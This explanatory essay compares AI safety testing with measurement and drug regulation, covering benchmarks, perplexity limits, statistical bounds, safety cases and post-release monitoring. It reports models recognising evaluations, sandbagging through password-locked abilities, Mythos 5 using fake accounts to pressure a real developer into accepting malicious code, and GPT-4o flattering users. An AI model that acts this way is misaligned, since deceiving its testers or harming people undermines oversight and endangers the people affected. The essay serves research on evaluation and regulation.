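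Their most promising idea, at least for a regulator, is to use uplift trials to check benchmarks. Researchers would collect results from several models and estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores. They could then use cheap benchmarks to predict the uplift from a minor new version, and save human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. Medicine validates surrogate endpoints in a similar way. This would tie scores to what people can do with a model in an experiment, which is much closer to harm than a score alone, but researchers would still have to guess how many people would actually try to cause harm. The relationship also might not hold for a much more capable model, which is when a regulator would need it most.

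### Samples with known answers

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water has to show that its instrument reads correctly. It can buy a reference material, a stable sample with a known lead content, and measure it alongside the unknown samples. If the material is certified to contain 50 units and the instrument reads 40, the instrument is wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells reference materials for many products, including steel and peanut butter.

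Laboratories use positive controls for a related purpose. In a common test for substances that damage DNA, technicians expose some bacteria to the chemical under study and others to a chemical known to cause mutations, then count the mutant colonies in each group. If few appear in the second group, something has gone wrong with the bacteria or the procedure. The laboratory discards the run, because a test that fails this way would make every chemical look safe.

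Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology", the science of measurement behind reference materials. Evaluators mostly compare models through benchmarks, which are public or private collections of tasks. A benchmark is a measuring instrument, but evaluators often use it as a reference material too, by treating old scores on it as fixed points for judging new ones.

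A benchmark works badly as a reference material, partly because its tasks can end up in a model's training data once they are public, and a high score may then reflect memory. McFadyen and colleagues give this as a possible problem for the newer models on FrontierMath. A sealed sample containing lead does not have this problem, because publishing the lead concentration does not change it.

Models can also become too capable for the tasks to measure. AISI's narrow cyber suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Within 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. AISI found that success rates without a token limit were so high that it could no longer calculate the task length at which models begin to fail. It therefore kept the low limit for comparisons over time, knowing that this understates what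 the models can do. The resulting trend is usable, but a regulator could not treat it as an estimate of how dangerous the models are.

### Perplexity as a common scale

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, which avoids some of these problems (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated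 milestone.

Testers measure perplexity on the base model, before it is trained as an assistant, so the result does not depend on prompts, tools or the number of attempts. Perplexity can also show progress long after models have solved every task in a benchmark. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year.

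Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but not the use of loss alone as a limit. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures he used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

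Kaplan concluded that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but a safety limit needs to account for the most it could do. A limit of 0.1 mg/kg is useful because serious harm is unlikely below it, whereas a model on the permitted side of a loss limit could still become much more capable through further training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that, with perplexity held constant, open-weight models' capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' models, especially if a cap pushed all their effort into later training.

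Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Pachocki had himself acknowledged that developers' figures are hard to compare because each company tests on its own data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set, and they would support a perplexity limit as one measure among several. Kaplan likewise wants to keep loss as a measure, alongside the finished model's capability and direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring. Perplexity would then help track training progress, which it seems to do well, without also having to serve as a proxy for danger.

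### What could serve as a reference

Open-weight models offer a better answer to the lack of stable samples. Anyone can store a copy of the weights, and tests published later will not be in its training data. If two laboratories run the same copy and get very different scores, they know the difference comes from their methods. They would need to fix the scaffold and token budget and allow for some randomness, just as chemists specify how to handle a sample.

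A reference does not always need a known true value. In the early 1920s, manufacturers measured the strength of insulin by its effect on rabbits, which varied from animal to animal. An international committee set aside a batch of dried insulin and defined the unit as the activity of a certain weight of it, about three decades before anyone worked out insulin's chemical structure. AI evaluators could similarly calibrate against a few stored models, even though nobody knows those models' "true" hacking ability. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so references drawn from open models would be least helpful at the top of the scale.

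Human performance can extend the scale upwards, and an hour of expert work means more to a regulator than a benchmark point. But experts differ in speed. AISI timed people on just over a third of its cyber tasks, relied on estimates for the rest, and had only a few human results for the six longest. Collecting many more results on those six would be expensive, because each takes at least a day of a specialist's time.

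NIST is an obvious candidate to maintain reference materials for AI evaluation. It already sells reference samples to chemists, and it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Its chemists' methods will not transfer directly, but its experience of getting laboratories to agree on a measurement should.

The closest equivalent to a positive control is a model that researchers have trained to have a dangerous skill and conceal it. Testers who do not know about the skill apply their usual methods. If they miss it, those methods deserve little trust when they find no dangerous skill in another model. Finding it supports the methods less strongly, because a planted skill may be easier to bring out than one that a model acquired in ordinary training.

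## Why a passed test does not show that a hazard is absent

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in its trials and none of them develops liver failure. If the drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of patients, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The trials therefore leave a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, a rate just below the bound would mean almost 1,000 cases of liver failure. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" widely known in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

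The bound loosens when researchers watch for many harms at once. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a simple correction in which the bound for M possible harms and n trials becomes ln(M/0.05)/n. For 100 harms and 3,000 patients, that is about 1 in 400. They also prove that if the list of possible harms is unlimited, the number of trials alone cannot give a useful bound, although the pattern of observed harms can. AI evaluators lack the fairly complete list of harms that drug reviewers have.

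The same arithmetic applies to AI models. If a model gives 3,000 harmless answers in a test, its rate of harmful answers could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model answering 100 million questions a day would give about 100,000 harmful answers a day.

### How far a clean result should move a regulator

A clean result is one in which the testers did not observe the hazard they were looking for. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much evidence it provides by comparing two hypotheses. Either the model gives harmful answers at an unsafe rate p_u, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate p_s. The chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p_u)^n in the first case and (1 − p_s)^n in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

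Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

If Λ is 1, the clean result is not evidence either way, and if Λ is near 0, the result strongly favours the acceptable rate. Kaur sets p_s at half of p_u and n at 520, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the unsafe rate is 1%, Λ is 0.07, which shifts the odds about 14-fold towards safety. A regulator who began at even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 7%. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the regulator's estimate would fall only to about 44%.

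| Unsafe rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio after a clean result | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 921,028 |

A regulator who started at even odds would want a 100-fold shift if releasing an unsafe model were 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur uses these results to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, since clean results are strong evidence about common harms even on tests of modest size. At a 1% rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. A model with that rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one also points towards the lower rate.

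*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval scheme modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The regulator would write a list of requirements for each model, and the developer would design experiments to show that the model meets each one. Specific requirements are easier to test statistically than a general claim of safety, because they can include a rate and a confidence level. For example, showing at 95% confidence that a model gives no more than one harmful answer in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a harmful answer, which is expensive but possible. The usual aviation target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to show by testing alone. Aircraft makers show that they meet this target by combining tests with analysis of how each part can fail, but AI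 developers have no comparable analysis of a neural network. *Certified Safe* lists the design of reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its scheme.

These sample sizes also assume that every prompt is an independent draw from the conditions of real use. Benchmark writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones. Drug trials can also be unrepresentative of real use, since they often exclude frail or elderly patients who will later take the drug. But attackers, unlike patients, search for the rare case that causes a failure, and they can publish the prompt that works. A weakness that one prompt in 10,000 triggers may hardly matter to ordinary users, but anyone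 who copies that prompt can exploit it.

### Failures that repetition does not fix

Running more trials reduces sampling error, but it may do nothing about elicitation failure, in which the testers' methods do not bring out an ability the model has. If the testers chose the wrong tools or allowed too little inference compute, the model would fail every time, even if they repeated the same attempt 10,000 times.

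If 100 of 200 models have a dangerous ability and a test detects it in 80 of them, with no false alarms, the other 20 will pass along with the 100 harmless models. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 120 chance of being dangerous, or about 17%. If the test detects only half of the dangerous models, the chance rises to 50 in 150, or about 33%.

Suppose the testers run the 80% test again on every model that passed. If the test missed the 20 dangerous models through bad luck, only four of them pass a second time, and the probability that a passing model is dangerous falls to about 4%. If those 20 passed because the testers' software lacked a tool the models needed, all 20 pass again and the probability stays at 17%. The regulator receives a second clean result in both cases, so it can't tell from that result which case applies.

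Kaur would measure the 80% with a positive control, a model known to have the ability, and complains that almost no laboratory reports the result. Kaur also warns that an expert's hundred successive prompts count as one trial, not a hundred, because each depends on the last. Still, if a good expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

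Toxicology tests can also fail to elicit a hazard. Some chemicals damage DNA only after the liver has altered them, so a test on bacteria alone would miss them. Toxicologists know to add rat liver extract to the dish because they understand roughly what the liver does to such chemicals.

AI researchers have studied this problem by deliberately hiding abilities, in one kind of experiment by training a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Ordinary prompts then produce low scores, but fine-tuning on a small number of good answers often brings the ability back. This is a reason to include fine-tuning in tests, especially because users with the weights can fine-tune the model themselves after release. These experiments are weaker evidence about abilities that nobody planted, for which testers may have no good answers to train on.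 Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "by now a commonplace" that tests can only set a lower bound on what a model can do.

### A subject that may recognise the test

An AI model may pass a safety test because it recognises the test and behaves differently during it. A chemical behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a river if the conditions are the same. Patients in a drug trial know they are being studied, and researchers try to hide who is taking the placebo because expectations can affect the results, but patients cannot choose to suppress liver damage during the trial. The nearest precedent is probably Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. Those engineers acted deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

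In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations examine what a model chooses to do, so good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspects that someone is checking. The figure does not show that the model was convinced it was being tested, acted on that possibility, or hid any ability. It would also be weaker evidence that the model can recognise tests if the model had the same suspicion just as often during ordinary work.

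Anthropic tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, by examining its internal states with interpretability tools. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to suggest that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator would need both estimates to correct the test results.

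A model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse as well as better. During a cyber evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, and then attacked them. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

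A model might also do less than it can because of how testers describe a task. Suppose it completed 30% of a set of coding tasks when testers presented them as product development, but only 20% when they presented the same tasks as safety research. A tester who saw only the second result would underestimate the completion rate the model can reach by a third.

Evaluators could give a model the same hazardous task under several descriptions and compare its scores. A large gap would suggest that the model was holding back under some descriptions. It would not by itself show that the model had recognised a test, since the model might instead have objected to the work. Equal scores would not rule out holding back, because the model might have done so under every description.

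### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

Defenders of the analogy can reply that a regulator does not have to rely on one passed test. A developer can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm in secret: stealth matching that of the most skilled people, and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own position and how to use it. Tests suggested that the model lacked both. If the argument worked, it would also help with the problem of models recognizing tests, because a model with little situational awareness is less likely to deceive its testers.

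*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case that took about four person-months. The reviewers found that nine of the 11 situational awareness tests measured whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The other two each measured something different, so DeepMind had about three distinct tests of situational awareness. Of the five stealth tests, only two meaningfully supported the claim of inability, and two others were weak evidence against it.

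The reviewers accepted that the model did poorly on these tasks, but found only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities in the settings where Google would use it. They also pointed out a circularity that DeepMind had partly acknowledged. A model with enough situational awareness to recognise these tests would have the ability and a motive to fail them on purpose, so low scores do not rule this out. The reviewers also objected to the first step, because large-scale harm can occur without exceptional stealth. In 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

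Barrett and colleagues still praised the case for being more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and its openness allowed outsiders to count the tests. They had limited contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case in a real deployment decision. Their criticisms therefore apply more to the published argument than to everything DeepMind knew.

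More varied tests would fix part of this, but Mahran gives a theoretical reason why they might not be enough. If a model exactly imitates a weaker one, no test based on answers can tell the two apart. A safety case based only on behaviour therefore depends on the assumption that the model is cooperating. That assumption seems fair if the model is too weak to plan a deception, but not if it may be capable of one. However, exact imitation is hard, and evaluators can examine more than answers. For example, adding random noise to a model's weights normally lowers its scores, but in some experiments it raised the scores of models that were underperforming on purpose.

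### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

When a behaviour is rare but the model is not hiding it, testers can estimate its rate without waiting for it to appear. One method, importance sampling, uses a second version of the model that misbehaves often. Testers collect its harmful answers and calculate how much less likely the original model is to produce each one. If the second version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give those answers, the estimated rate is one in a million. The estimate will be too low if the second version fails in different ways from the original.

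*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that computes a guaranteed lower bound on how often a model answers a prompt harmfully, instead of estimating the rate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the possible answers to a prompt form a branching tree. The algorithm steers its search towards branches likely to contain harmful text and adds up the model's original probabilities for the harmful answers it finds. The true rate cannot be lower than this sum, even if the search missed most of the tree. Ordinary sampling often finds no harmful answers and so gives a lower bound of zero. The algorithm can prove that a prompt is more dangerous than a clean test result suggested, but a lower bound cannot prove that the prompt is safe, and each bound covers only one prompt.

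Long tasks need a different calculation because an attacker can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which testers start the model ten times at each step and it fails every time. It calculates how many attempts at single steps someone could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps its progress. A hacker who keeps a stolen password after a failed attack is closer to the second case. Both numbers assume that the model is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which testers cannot check from the test alone.

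### Watching for harm after release

Health officials keep monitoring medical products after approval because trials can miss hazards. In 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Within a year, doctors had reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Health officials suspended the vaccine's use, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Later estimates put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000, too low for the original trials to establish. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each tested their product in more than 60,000 infants, with this complication in mind.

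The system often works less well than that. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count in which companies had fulfilled fewer than a third of their follow-up commitments after five years. Many commitments would not have revealed rare side effects even if companies had fulfilled them. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* counted 331 commitments for 61 products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012. Only 49 involved a clinical trial, and most of the rest belonged to a broad category that includes studies of manufacturing and quality.

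In some respects, AI companies are better placed than drug companies to find and fix problems after release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can screen millions of conversations a day and change the model for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Tests before release had missed the problem. This kind of monitoring could well be faster than anything in medicine at catching harms that are frequent, visible and individually small.

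Monitoring after release helps much less when the harm is sudden. Reports of fifteen sick infants were enough to stop RotaShield before it injured many more, but if someone uses a model to help release a pathogen, the first sign of harm may be an outbreak. Criminals do not report that a model helped them, and investigators may never learn which one they used. Monitoring also depends on being able to follow what a model is doing, and AISI warned in December that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

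Developers that publish a model's weights give up most of these controls. They cannot see what users ask a downloaded copy, and users can remove its safeguards. A drug regulator can order pharmacies to return their stock, and patients eventually run out of pills. If monitoring reveals a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, the developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies will keep working and their owners can make more.
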